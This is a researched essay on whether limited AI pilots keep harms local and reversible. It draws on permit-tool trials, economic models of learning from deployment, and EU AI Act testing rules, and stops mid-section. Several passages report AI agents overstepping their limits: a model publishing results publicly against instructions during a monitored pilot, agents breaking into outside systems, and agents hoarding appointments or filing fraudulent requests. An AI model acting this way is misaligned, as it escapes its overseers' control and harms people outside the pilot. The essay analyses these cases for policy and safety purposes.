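# Locality and reversibility assumptions behind limited-scope AI pilots

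## What a limited AI pilot assumes

A limited AI pilot deploys an AI system to a few users, in a few places or for a short time, so that its planners can see what goes wrong before they decide on wider use. It protects the public only if any harm stays among the people and systems the planners chose, and if someone can repair it afterwards.

In late August the City of Toronto (2026) launched a one-year pilot of this kind. An online tool reads a draft building-permit application and lists what looks missing, inconsistent or contrary to the zoning rules, so that the applicant can fix it before filing. The pilot covers additions, decks, garages and similar work on residential buildings with two units or fewer. Using the tool is optional, and city staff still review every application in full and make every final decision. The city will look at review times and application quality when it decides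 whether to extend the tool to other permits.

The planners assume a lot, but reasonably in this case. If the tool misses a fault, a reviewer should catch it, and the consequences fall on an applicant who chose to try the tool. If the pilot disappoints, the city takes the page down and people file as they did before.

Suppose that one office in the same city lets the software do the clerical work itself, opening the permit database, marking applications complete or incomplete, emailing applicants and booking inspections. The pilot is still limited to one office and one year, but each email goes outside the office once the software sends it, and an inspection slot given to one builder is not available to another. The usual advice is to start small, and the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, quoted by Government Technology, recommends a pilot in one city department, limited to internal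 staff. That is sensible advice about who should use the system first, but restricting the users does not by itself restrict who is affected.

### Locality and reversibility

Strictly speaking, a pilot is a deployment deliberately limited in users, place, time or permissions and meant to inform a decision about wider use. A small deployment is not a pilot if its owner has already decided to expand it.

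Locality is the assumption that a pilot's harms fall only on its chosen participants, systems and places. Any effect on people or systems outside the pilot, good or bad, is spillover. The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* records that permit reviewers in a trial of similar software suggested offering earlier intake dates or expedited review to applicants who pre-screen their plans. With a fixed number of reviewers, faster review for these applicants could well delay everyone else, including people who have never heard of the pilot. Planners try to prevent harmful spillover through containment, meaning technical, legal or physical limits meant to keep a pilot's effects inside its boundary.

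In *Reversible Experiments*, Bergen (2015) considers a technology reversible only if people can both stop its further development and deployment in society and undo its undesirable consequences. He works out this test for the burial of high-level nuclear waste.

Meeting the first condition takes more than an off switch. When Bergen wrote, the United States had no working repository for civil nuclear waste, and in 2011 its government had given up on Yucca Mountain, the only site it had pursued since 1987. Yet burial remained the country's preferred answer. Bergen attributes this to smaller commitments that had built up, including regulations, test sites, institutional habits and a shared idea of what "safe" means. Each takes some effort or money to reverse, and together they left little money or attention for the alternatives. If he is right, a technology can become hard to abandon even when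 almost no one is using it, so keeping an AI pilot small may not keep the decision open.

It doesn't always happen, though. Before staff had written up the trial, Seattle was already expecting a public roll-out in 2026, according to GeekWire's *Seattle to deploy AI to speed up housing and small business permit*. Route Fifty's *Cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* (2026) reports that, despite the announced date, city officials judged in June 2026 that they were not ready to adopt the tool fully and were still looking for funding and logistical support.

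Bergen grants that nobody can undo a problem by going back in time and starting over, and he ranks the practical substitutes. The best is remediation, in which people remove the source of the problem and the surrounding system largely recovers on its own. The next is reconstruction, in which they remove the source and actively rebuild the earlier state. The third is containment, which Bergen uses to mean leaving the source in place and shielding potential victims from it. The last is compensating the victims when shielding fails. In a permit office, reconstruction might mean deleting a faulty rule and reissuing every decision that relied on it, and compensation might mean paying a builder who lost a season of work.

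The environmental ethicist Holmes Rolston III, quoted in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, set a stricter standard than Bergen's ranking. He held that people should not disturb an ecosystem in a way that prevents them from putting it back "as it was". Few pilots would meet that standard. Bergen's ranking is more usable, provided the planners specify how fully they can reverse the pilot.

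Either of Bergen's conditions can hold without the other. In one part of Seattle's trial, the software passed 6.4% of checks where a human reviewer required a correction. Without a reviewer to catch such errors, the same tool could approve a house that stands too close to its neighbour for fire safety. The city could shut the tool down within an hour, but the house may already be partly built. Conversely, an office can correct each mistaken letter its software sends and still be unable to give up the software, because the clerks who knew the old procedure have left and the records now fit only the new one.

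### Why small experiments look like the answer

Pilots are attractive because of the Collingridge dilemma, a problem that David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology studies, described in 1980. People can change a technology easily early on, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow", in the words quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

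*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 it was easy to alter how people built and used cars, but impossible to foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the effects are well known, but the car is very hard to change. This is partly because changing a mature technology means changing many others that have grown up around it. There is also a political reason. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the difficulty to the constituencies that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it.

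Collingridge put little faith in better forecasting. He advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that they can discover a mistake quickly and at little expense, that the mistake does little harm, and that they can undo that harm quickly and at little expense. Genus and Stirling add that he wanted societies to keep several technical options open, and that many small units make it easier to change course than a few very large ones.

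Small-scale experiments seem to offer this kind of decision. The philosopher Karl Popper argued for piecemeal social engineering. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains it, reformers should change one institution at a time, watch the result and adjust, because nobody can untangle causes from effects when many institutions change at once. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (Van de Poel, 2015) applies the idea to new technologies and adds a list of ethical conditions. Society introduces the technology gradually, monitors what happens and uses the findings to improve both the technology and the way it comes into use. Such a pilot appears to escape the dilemma altogether, because knowledge that normally arrives late becomes available while change is still easy.

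Popper wanted experiments to be small so that reformers could trace causes, but it does not follow that the effects stay inside the institution being changed. He also held that long-range forecasts work only for systems that are isolated and stationary, such as the solar system, and that social systems are never either. He was arguing against prophets of history, so the point hardly refutes piecemeal reform, but anyone who accepts it cannot treat a permit office as isolated.

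Croy has a different complaint, that correctability costs money and early on nobody can know how much to spend or what to spend it on. In 1908 nobody could have priced a programme to monitor air pollution, because nobody had the foresight or the instruments for one. Pilots have a similar problem. They are good at catching the mistakes their planners thought to look for, but other mistakes may have a long detection delay, the time between a harmful event and its discovery by someone able to stop it. If a harm takes two years to surface, a one-year pilot will look like a success. Croy still thinks that people can usually predict consequences to some degree, and that developers should always keep some correctable options among those they pursue.

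### From advice to action

How much this matters depends on what the AI system can do. Government Technology reports that planning staff in Bellevue, Washington, have an assistant that looks up the zoning rules for a parcel of land and drafts replies to residents. A planner who thinks a draft is wrong can delete it, and the error has no further effect. The City of Portland's *One conversation at a time* describes a pilot of a chatbot to help customers book the right type of permit appointment, and they too can disregard its answers. People do follow bad advice, so a chatbot can still cause harm, but most of the consequences depend on a person acting on what it says.

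An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by choosing and taking actions itself. Typically, someone gives a model a goal and a set of tools. The model produces a request, say to search a database, and ordinary software runs it and returns the result. The model reads the result and chooses its next request, and so on until it stops. Tool access is permission for an AI system to act through other software, such as email, a browser, a database or a payment system. Cities are beginning to move toward using agents. Lancaster, California, plans a phased deployment that starts with "agentic" workflows to screen permit applications, according to StateScoop. The Burnes Center's *AI agents are coming for government* describes how agents from outside government could burden public services by reserving scarce appointments, submitting fraudulent requests or generating more traffic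 than the systems can handle.

When an agent works without asking for approval, employees usually discover its mistakes in a log, after the email has gone out or the record has changed. Some actions are easy to undo, as when an administrator restores a database from the previous night's backup, but a sent message is hard to take back. An office can require a person to approve each action beforehand, which gives that person a chance to stop mistakes, but the office then loses much of the speed that made the agent attractive.

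Both kinds of product run on a model, which differs from other models largely in its weights, the numbers learned in training. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it and run it on other suitable machines. A city that buys an AI service normally uses the model through the vendor and never has the weights, so ending the pilot ends the city's access but leaves the model in place.

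Effects can therefore leave a pilot in four ways. Someone may copy the weights and run the model outside the planners' control. Data that users enter or the system generates may end up in other databases and in the training data for later models. An agent's tool actions may alter records, accounts or inboxes belonging to people outside the pilot. Users may also pass on what they learned, believed or received to people who didn't take part.

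### Evaluation, pilot and staged release

Officials use the word "pilot" loosely. Seattle's pilot, which ran from March to October 2025, was mostly a pre-release evaluation, a test of a system before it does real work. Evaluators often run such tests in a test environment, a computer system meant to be isolated from all others. Employees of the vendor, CivCheck, loaded 29 applications that had already passed the city's intake screening, and the software found 48 of the 55 errors within its scope that human screeners had recorded. For another 57 applications, still under review, city staff did their normal work and then compared it with the software's results. No applicant used the software to prepare a filing.

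The pilot itself would come next. City staff recommended making it optional for applicants and limiting it to completeness checks. CivCheck would first have to pass a new security review and an updated AI review. Full deployment would follow, ideally with a link to the city's permit system, an option that was not explored in the trial.

In a staged release, by contrast, a developer or an agency has already decided to release the system and widens access step by step, mainly to control the pace. The categories can overlap, since Toronto will add features in stages during its pilot, and one product can be in several categories at once. CivCheck told reporters that it was working with more than 20 cities, some on pilot projects and some on full implementation, according to Route Fifty. If Seattle stopped using the product, it would still be in use elsewhere. This is a problem for Bergen's first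 condition, which concerns use in a society rather than in one office.

Evidence from one of these exercises does not automatically apply to another. Seattle staff projected that the tool could cut the median time to pass intake by 46 days, from 54.5 days to 8, assuming that it could automate every intake check and that applicants would fix every error before filing. With the checks CivCheck had actually configured, the same method gives 29 days. Tests on old files cannot show whether applicants will heed the tool, ignore it or learn to game it. An opt-in pilot would show some of this, but only for volunteers, who may differ from other applicants. A full release would add the remaining applicants, the database connection and whatever version of the software the vendor is selling by then. CivCheck adjusted its checks during the trial, and a larger company bought it before the trial ended.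 The gap between a test and a release is wider for agents, because in a properly isolated test no email reaches a real person, so evaluators learn what the agent tries to do but very little about what happens next.

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Some think limited deployment is the best way to learn about AI systems, because real use reveals problems that forecasts and laboratory tests miss. Others would accept a pilot only after someone has verified the limits meant to contain its effects. Still others argue that certain harms spread too far or last too long to learn about safely by trial and error.

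## The case for learning through limited deployment

Supporters of limited deployment point out that many harms appear only in real use. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a tool from the software company Epic that warned hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. A trial on a few wards would probably have exposed the problem, because sepsis becomes apparent within days and staff would have been watching for it anyway. Simply waiting another year would not have exposed it.

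*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) explains why tests before release predict risk poorly. Harm depends on the larger system in which a model is deployed, how many people use it, and how its abilities interact with individual users, the economy and society. A test environment contains little of this. A government that holds a system back until it understands the harms may therefore wait a long time, because it is also preventing the use that would produce the evidence, and people go without the system's benefits during the wait.

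### A two-period example

Suppose full use of an AI system brings 10 units of benefit per period for two periods. There is a 20% chance that the system is harmful, in which case full use also does 100 units of harm per period. Society could refuse the system, could launch it fully and withdraw it after the first period if it proves harmful, or could start with a 1% pilot that shows whether it is harmful and expand only if it is safe.

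| Choice | Period one | Period two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full launch, withdrawn if harmful | 10 − (0.2 × 100) = −10 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | −2 |
| 1% pilot, then full use if safe | 0.01 × (−10) = −0.1 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 7.9 |

Society gets the same information from the full launch and the pilot, so both have an expected gain of 8 in the second period. The pilot's expected loss in the first period is a hundredth of the full launch's. Being able to withdraw the system greatly improves the full launch, which would otherwise be worth −20, but its expected first-period loss still exceeds the later gain.

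The figure of 7.9 is based on the assumptions that damage is proportional to use, so that 1% of the use does 1% of the damage, and that it ends when use ends. The figure would not hold if the damage spread beyond the pilot or outlasted it.

It also assumes that the pilot always shows correctly whether the system is harmful. If the pilot caught only 90% of harmful systems, and never raised a false alarm, its value would fall to 6.1, because society would sometimes expand a harmful system. If it caught fewer than about 56%, even a clean result would not justify expanding, and the pilot would be a small waste.

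A laboratory test that always revealed the truth would be worth 8, slightly more than the pilot, because nobody would be harmed during the test. So the argument for pilots depends on the empirical claim that real use exposes harms that laboratory tests miss.

### How Gans's regulator learns

The economist Joshua Gans built a model around this claim in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He was responding to calls for delay, including the request in a 2023 open letter that laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In the model, a single regulator chooses how widely society adopts AI in each of two periods. Adoption in the first period is x₁, a share between 0 and 1. Full adoption brings a benefit b per period. With probability µ, the technology is harmful and full adoption also causes damage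 d per period, where d is larger than b. Both benefit and damage scale with adoption.

If the technology is harmful, the regulator sees evidence of it in the first period with probability x₁. At 30% adoption, for instance, there is a 30% chance of finding out. If the technology is safe, no evidence of harm appears. One sighting of harm therefore settles the matter, but silence could mean either that the technology is safe or that the harm has not surfaced yet. After a silent first period the regulator revises the probability of harm to

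µ̃ = µ(1 − x₁) / [µ(1 − x₁) + (1 − µ)]

The fraction divides the chance that the technology is harmful but the harm stayed hidden by the total chance of seeing no harm. Gans sums up the rule as "no news is good news". If the regulator starts with a 20% probability of harm and half the economy adopts AI without incident, that probability falls to 11%. After full adoption without incident, it falls to zero.

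This gives the regulator a second reason to allow early adoption, on top of the immediate benefit. A regulator who expects the benefit to exceed the damage would adopt fully in any case. More interesting is a pessimist, who expects a loss in the first period but may accept it in order to learn. When adoption is reversible, full adoption is worth

b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b

where δ is the weight the regulator puts on the second period. The first two terms are the expected result of period one. The last is the benefit of period two, which society collects only if the technology is safe. The total is positive when µ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). (Gans's 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoff formula gives a plus.) With a benefit of 10, damage of 100 and equal weight on both periods, the threshold is about 18%. A regulator with no prospect of learning would refuse the technology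 at anything above 10%. Learning thus justifies accepting a good deal more risk, though not quite the 20% in the example, which is why the full launch there came out at −2.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman recommend delay because in their model people learn about the technology over time, whether or not anyone uses it. Gans mainly argues that their advice depends on this assumption. A pause is cautious if people use it to learn, but if they can learn only by using the technology, a pause mostly postpones the learning.

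Gans then considers irreversible adoption, where whatever share of the economy adopts AI in the first period must keep it in the second, even if it proves harmful. This gives optimists a reason to slow down. With the same benefit and damage and an 8% chance of harm, a regulator who could withdraw the technology would launch it fully, while one who could not would do best to start at about 64% and move to full adoption if no harm appeared. A mild pessimist might still allow some adoption, because good news would justify expanding it. At an 11% chance of harm, the best starting point is about 45%.

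These are very large "pilots", and when adoption is reversible, the best choice in Gans's model is either no adoption or full adoption, never a pilot, because the chance of discovering harm rises only in proportion to use. A 1% pilot has a 1% chance of exposing a harmful system. If it runs without incident, the regulator's estimate that the system is harmful drops from 20% to 19.8%, which is too little to justify expansion, and the pilot is worth −0.1 instead of 7.9. Adoption in the first period would have to reach 56% before a lack of incidents was enough to justify it. Gans makes a good case for learning from use, but it does not follow that regulators would learn much from a small pilot.

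How much a limited deployment teaches depends on the harm. A trial in a few wards is enough to show that a sepsis alarm does not go off. Other harms appear only with wider use. Gans mentions a social media algorithm that seems harmless in the short term but changes behaviour more broadly once many people use it. He also mentions generative AI in schools, which may demotivate students by making them harder to assess, but may also give them new ways to learn. He argues that laboratory tests can find only direct effects and miss those that emerge as everyone adjusts. That is plausible, but small pilots miss some of these harms too. A trial in one school, for example, would miss most of the effects that emerge as everyone adjusts.

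The model also makes optimistic assumptions about withdrawal. In the reversible case, the regulator ends the damage by ending the use. Even in the irreversible case, the damage stays proportional to the adoption that society cannot undo. Gans varies one of Bergen's two conditions, whether people can stop using the technology, but leaves out the other, whether they can undo its effects.

Stopping the use of a technology requires an alternative. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) gives the example of nuclear reactors. Heavy-water designs at first had lower running costs and were probably safer, but companies developed light-water reactors for civilian power because those had been chosen for submarines, and the alternatives fell behind. Gans recommends public support for a variety of AI designs, so that regulators have another option if the leading one proves harmful. In his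 later model, however, it can be better to put even more research into the leading technology until its benefits exceed its harms.

Gans also notes that policymakers can learn from adoption in other countries. This gives each of them a reason to let others go first, so there may be too little experimentation overall. The same presumably applies to cities, since Toronto's results will be useful to permit offices that took no risk to get them.

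### Release or sandbox, then release or withdraw

Small tests are central to the model in Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. A developer may sell a system to a limited number of users in the first period, and the chance of learning something from them is

π = (n/κ)^α

where n is the number of users, κ is the number at which information becomes certain, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The smaller α is, the more a small test reveals. At the extreme, a tiny group is enough for certainty, as in the example of the 1% pilot. Guerreiro and colleagues also treat silence differently from Gans. If a test produces no information, beliefs stay where they were, and a system that was too risky to release before the test is still too risky afterwards.

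The value of a test also depends on its size. Suppose that certainty would require testing the whole population and that α is one half, so the chance of learning grows with the square root of the number of users. In the two-period example, a 1% pilot would have a 10% chance of settling the question and would be worth 0.7. The best test would cover 16% of the population and be worth 1.6. Both values are positive but well below 7.9.

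Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-stage policy. In the first stage, the regulator compares a system's expected benefit with the harm it is likely to do to everyone. If the benefit is larger, the developer may release the system at once. If not, the regulator requires a test and caps the number of users at the point where the information gained from one more user is just worth the harm expected from adding that user. This kind of limited test is the idea behind a regulatory sandbox, a supervised legal scheme for trying a product under special rules. In the second stage, the regulator reviews the results and either approves the system for general release or orders its withdrawal.

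More than 50 financial regulators have adopted such sandboxes since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced the idea in 2015. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Project Glasswing, the AI company Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as evidence that developers sometimes limit a release voluntarily to learn about its risks.

Economists would more usually propose a Pigouvian tax, which charges whoever causes a harm for the cost to others. One version makes the developer pay for damage after it happens. This works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, but Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers tend to be more optimistic. Suppose the developer in the example puts the chance of harm at 5%, not 20%. It expects to pay 5 against revenue of 10, so it launches to everyone, while the regulator expects society to lose 10. Limited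 liability makes this worse. If the developer cannot pay more than it earns, a bill of 100 is capped at 10, and even a developer who accepts the 20% figure expects to pay only 2.

The other version charges the developer in advance for the damage the regulator expects. This can discourage a premature full launch, but it leads to tests of the wrong size. A developer who is nearly sure a system is safe is also nearly sure the test will clear it, and so sees more value in testing. Under the square-root rule, the developer with the 5% estimate would test on about 23% of the population instead of 16%. The regulator could adjust the tax if it knew what the developer believed, but pessimists would then pay less, so developers would have a reason to feign pessimism. A single tax rate can be right on average but wrong for most developers.

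With a cap, the regulator doesn't need to know what developers believe. Every developer at least as optimistic as the regulator wants to test on at least as many people as the cap allows, so they all stop at the cap. The tax that fails here is specifically one proportional to sales. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax that confiscated the revenue of any developer who chose the wrong number of users would also work, though it would effectively be a cap.

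Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* reaches a different conclusion, that making developers liable for harm often works better than restricting a technology in advance. Liability has a lot to recommend it if developers judge the risks about as well as the regulator does and can pay for the damage, and it avoids blocking useful systems. The case for compulsory testing is stronger if developers are overconfident or would go bankrupt before paying, and bankruptcy seems hard to rule out for the most serious harms.

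Gans, like Guerreiro and colleagues, assumes proportionality, meaning that a test on few people does little harm in total. Neither paper assumes locality, since in both models the harm can fall on people who never use the system. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for catastrophic outcomes, but the harm from these is also smaller when there are fewer users, and a system has no effect on the second period once the developer withdraws it. They treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight. A test is then pointless because nobody can act on the result, so the regulator approves the systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbids the rest.

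### What developers say

AI companies make a similar argument without the algebra. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its approach iterative deployment, which Fortune (2025) describes as releasing systems, learning from how people use them, and refining safety measures accordingly. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, gives the company's reasons. If AI jumped suddenly from solving toy problems to transforming the world, today's systems would teach developers little about the one that mattered, so it would make sense to practise extreme caution early. OpenAI says it took this approach with GPT-2, a language model that it at first withheld for fear of malicious use. It now expects steady progress, in which developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. On that view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", and gradual release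 also gives society time to adapt.

Fortune reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the statement but accused the company of rewriting its own history. That dispute matters less here than the premise of continuity. A pilot of one system is good preparation for the next if the two behave much alike, but not if a new ability brings new kinds of failure.

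OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an episode that supports the case for pilots better than it supports that premise. The company gave some of its staff limited, monitored access to a model that could work unaided for very long periods, and the model took unwanted actions that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can halt the session. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the new safeguards.

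This is close to what an advocate of pilots would hope for. While few people had access, the company found failures that its tests had missed, and it was able to stop. But this is the company's account of its own success. The failures also arose because the new model was more persistent than earlier ones, so experience with those had been a poor guide. In one case, the model published a result on a public website after OpenAI had told it to report only internally. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. They were probably glad to have it, and the leak did no obvious harm, but OpenAI could not take it back.

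In the months before November 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into government systems and several companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described these incidents that November as part of the learning process and argued that facing reality is the only known way to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report. He may be right that OpenAI could not have learned as much otherwise, but the companies whose systems the agents entered had not agreed to take part. Guerreiro and colleagues predict such disagreements, because a developer gets all the value of what it learns but bears only part of the harm.

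In its 2025 statement, OpenAI accepts that some future models may pose unacceptable risks even given their benefits. It would then probably test those models in secure settings, and might restrict them to trusted users or release only tools that the models had developed. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, goes further and calls for shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

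### Resilience and the pace of institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer a different kind of support for gradual deployment. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in the technology. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they would ask how to make drug testing faster and more efficient. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they object to making the status quo a goal in itself, as they think people do when they resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

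If they are right about the pace, there should usually be time to act on a pilot's findings before wide use. Seattle's wait for funding and logistical support is a small example. Pilots could also help institutions change. A permit office, for instance, would struggle to write good procedures for correcting an agent's mistakes before seeing some of them.

Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences against AI risks, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected of them. They value it partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so society cannot rely on keeping every dangerous system out of the wrong hands. Gans gives examples of what governments could build in advance, including stronger cyber-security, better social security and education for people whose jobs disappear, and a time-stamped library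 of historical records that would help expose later forgeries.

Resilience reduces the harm from learning through deployment, but it can also make a pilot less necessary. If better defences cut the damage in the two-period example from 100 to 40, a full launch with withdrawal is worth 10 and the 1% pilot only 8.02. Gans likewise finds that when adoption is reversible, the less damage a harmful system can do, the less reason there is to adopt it early just to learn whether it is harmful. So an argument for resilience is not automatically an argument for pilots, although a society unsure of its defences would have good reason to want both.

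Defences also have to be in place before the harm arrives. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to safeguard against the risks. If so, organisations can install AI faster than they prepare for its failures, and slow institutional change would then leave them less protected instead of giving them more time.

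## The case for pilots only behind verified limits

Some people accept that real use reveals problems that laboratories miss, but would not start a pilot until someone has shown that its limits work. In their view, a permit office trying out an agent that sends email and edits records should test the limits before the agent handles a real application. Staff would tell the agent to email an outside address and confirm that the mail server blocks the message. They would also cut off the agent's access halfway through a task, check that nothing keeps running, and restore a copy of the database from backup.

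The two-period example gives a rough idea of what such checks are worth. The 1% pilot was worth 7.9 because a harmful system did only 1% of its possible damage, and did none after the pilot ended. Suppose instead that the limits may fail, and that a harmful system then does its full 100 units of damage in both periods, even though the planners shut the pilot down. If q is the chance that the limits fail, the pilot is worth

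7.9 − 0.2 × q × (200 − 1) = 7.9 − 39.8q

Here 0.2 is the chance that the system is harmful, and 199 is the extra damage if it escapes. When q is above about 20%, society does better by refusing the system. At 10% the pilot is still worth 3.9, so a supporter of early deployment would go ahead. But if the planners could first verify whether the limits worked, and ran the pilot only if they did, the value would rise to 0.9 × 7.9, or 7.1.

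Time spent checking shortens the period of full use. If each period lasts a year, a 10% chance of failure would justify spending up to about five months on the check, and a 1% chance up to about two weeks. Much of the disagreement with supporters of early deployment is therefore about how likely the limits are to fail and how much damage would follow. Toronto's permit tool, which only gives advice, hardly needs such a check.

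No real check is certain, of course. Testers try the escape routes they can think of, and an agent may find another.

### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

Van de Poel gives the most detailed list of conditions for experiments of this kind. He took the rules for medical research in the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the US Common Rule, matched each article to a principle of bioethics, and rewrote the resulting duties for technology.

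| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits. 2. Monitoring, with attention to privacy. 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop. 4. Containment of risks as far as reasonably possible. 5. Deliberate scaling up. 6. A flexible set-up that avoids lock-in. 7. No undermining of resilience. |
| Doing good | 8. A reasonable expectation of social benefit. 9. Clear responsibilities, including for stopping. |
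| Respect for autonomy | 10. Informed subjects. 11. Approval by democratically legitimate bodies. 12. Influence for subjects over the experiment. 13. Freedom to withdraw. |
| Justice | 14. Exclusion of vulnerable people, or extra protection or benefit for them. 15. A fair distribution of hazards and benefits. 16. Reversal of harm or, if that is impossible, compensation. |

Condition 3 requires both the ability and the willingness to end a pilot, and willingness is easy to overlook. A city's contract may let it end a pilot at any time, but nobody may want to after the city has announced the pilot and cut staff. One remedy is to write down in advance which results would end the pilot and who has the authority to end it.

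In condition 4, van de Poel asks people to prevent harm as far as they reasonably can, and to stop or adapt the experiment when harm occurs. He doesn't require that an experiment do no harm, because the possibility of unknown harm is what makes a technology experimental.

Scaling up gradually is meant to avoid large-scale harm and improve learning. These aims can conflict, as in Gans's model, because planners may learn very little from a very small step. With an agent, planners can expand its permissions instead of its number of users. An office might let the agent read the permit database in the first month, draft changes in the second and make them in the third.

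Lock-in, in van de Poel's sense, means that people no longer consider other technical options or find it much harder to switch to them. To avoid it, a permit office could keep using its old procedure for some applications and store its records in a format that other software can read. This costs money, and the office gets no return on that money if the pilot succeeds.

Condition 7 draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that trying to anticipate and prevent risks often weakens people's ability to cope with surprises. Containment deals mainly with the risks planners expect, so van de Poel wants society to remain able to absorb unexpected ones.

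He asks for collective approval by a democratic body instead of individual consent. It may be impossible to identify everyone a technology affects, and giving each of them a veto would block projects of great benefit to everyone else. The information people need for an informed choice may not exist yet either. He adds the conditions on influence, withdrawal and fairness so that a majority cannot simply sacrifice a few people. Collective approval suits pilots with spillover better than a consent form does, because a city council at least represents residents who never use the software.

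Making containment a strict precondition goes further than van de Poel does. He treats all sixteen conditions as duties that hold unless a stronger moral reason overrides them, and he warns against using them as a checklist. Under condition 16, a pilot could do irreversible harm and still be acceptable if someone compensated the victims. The argument for a stricter rule is that planners can improve monitoring or fairness during a pilot but may be unable to repair a failure of containment. But a strict rule would also stop some pilots that nearly everyone would want. A sepsis alarm on a few wards takes nurses away from patients outside the trial, and it would be absurd to forbid the trial for that reason. It makes more sense to demand stronger proof of containment as the harm from a leak grows or becomes harder to undo.

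### Testing on real people under EU law

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024 and amended in July 2026, makes several of these ideas legal duties. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and policing. The Act exempts research and testing before a product's release, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer can therefore run laboratory evaluations without following the Act, but a trial on real job applicants must meet its conditions.

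Outside a regulatory sandbox, such a trial needs a real-world testing plan. Under Article 3(53), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the plan must describe the test's objectives, methods and monitoring, and its "geographical, population and temporal scope". The article does not list permissions alongside these limits on place, users and time, although a plan could include them under methodology or conduct.

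artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* sets out the other main conditions. The developer submits the test plan to a national regulator for approval. If the regulator doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except in countries whose law doesn't allow tacit approval. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants verified limits, because a test can lawfully begin without any official having read the plan. In a sandbox, by contrast, the developer and the authority have to agree on a plan.

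A test may last no longer than necessary and at most six months. The developer can extend it by up to six more months if they notify the regulator beforehand and explain why. Participants must give informed consent, except in law enforcement tests where asking for consent would make the test impossible. In that case the test must have no negative effect on them, and the developer must delete their personal data afterwards. Qualified people with the authority to do the job must oversee every test.

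Regulators can demand information and make unannounced inspections. The developer must report any serious incident. It must also reduce the danger immediately or, failing that, suspend or end the test, and it must have a procedure for recalling the system promptly. Under Article 76, regulators can themselves suspend a test, end it or order changes if they have reason to think the developer is not meeting the conditions.

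Article 60(4)(k) makes reversibility a legal requirement, allowing a test only if the system's "predictions, recommendations or decisions" can be "effectively reversed and disregarded". Software that advises a person can meet this requirement. If a hiring tool ranks an applicant unfairly, a recruiter can ignore the ranking, or withdraw a rejection while the job is still open.

Suppose a company tests a hiring agent on 50 consenting applicants, and the agent also emails referees and books interviews. It writes to one applicant's current employer, who did not know she was looking for another job. Under Article 60(5), she can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it, and can demand the deletion of her data. But withdrawal does not affect "the activities already carried out". The drafters presumably wanted to keep earlier work lawful, but in practice withdrawing also leaves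 the message in her employer's inbox.

It is unclear whether the reversal clause covers that email. The Act's definition of an AI system lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as possible outputs, but the reversal clause leaves out content. The company could argue that the clause does not apply because an email is content, but then the clause would not cover much of what an agent does. The applicant could argue that sending the email was a decision, and that the test was unlawful because nobody could reverse it. That reading would forbid almost any agent that contacts people without approval.

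Consent has a similar limit. The Act defines a subject as a person who participates in the test, which probably excludes the employer and the referees. An applicant who declined to take part but loses an interview slot to someone the agent booked is probably not a subject either. The test can go ahead without these people's consent, and they can't withdraw from it.

The Act does give outsiders some protection. The developer is liable under existing law for any damage it causes during the test. Serious incidents include serious harm to property, the environment, or the health of any person, whether or not they took part. Outsiders may therefore receive compensation after a test, but they have no say in it beforehand. A lost interview slot would rarely count as a serious incident, and it would be difficult to prove that the agent caused the loss.

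Disruption of critical infrastructure counts as a serious incident in its own right only if it is both serious and irreversible. A long power cut that engineers eventually repair might therefore not qualify, though it still could if it injured people or damaged property.

### Narrower permissions

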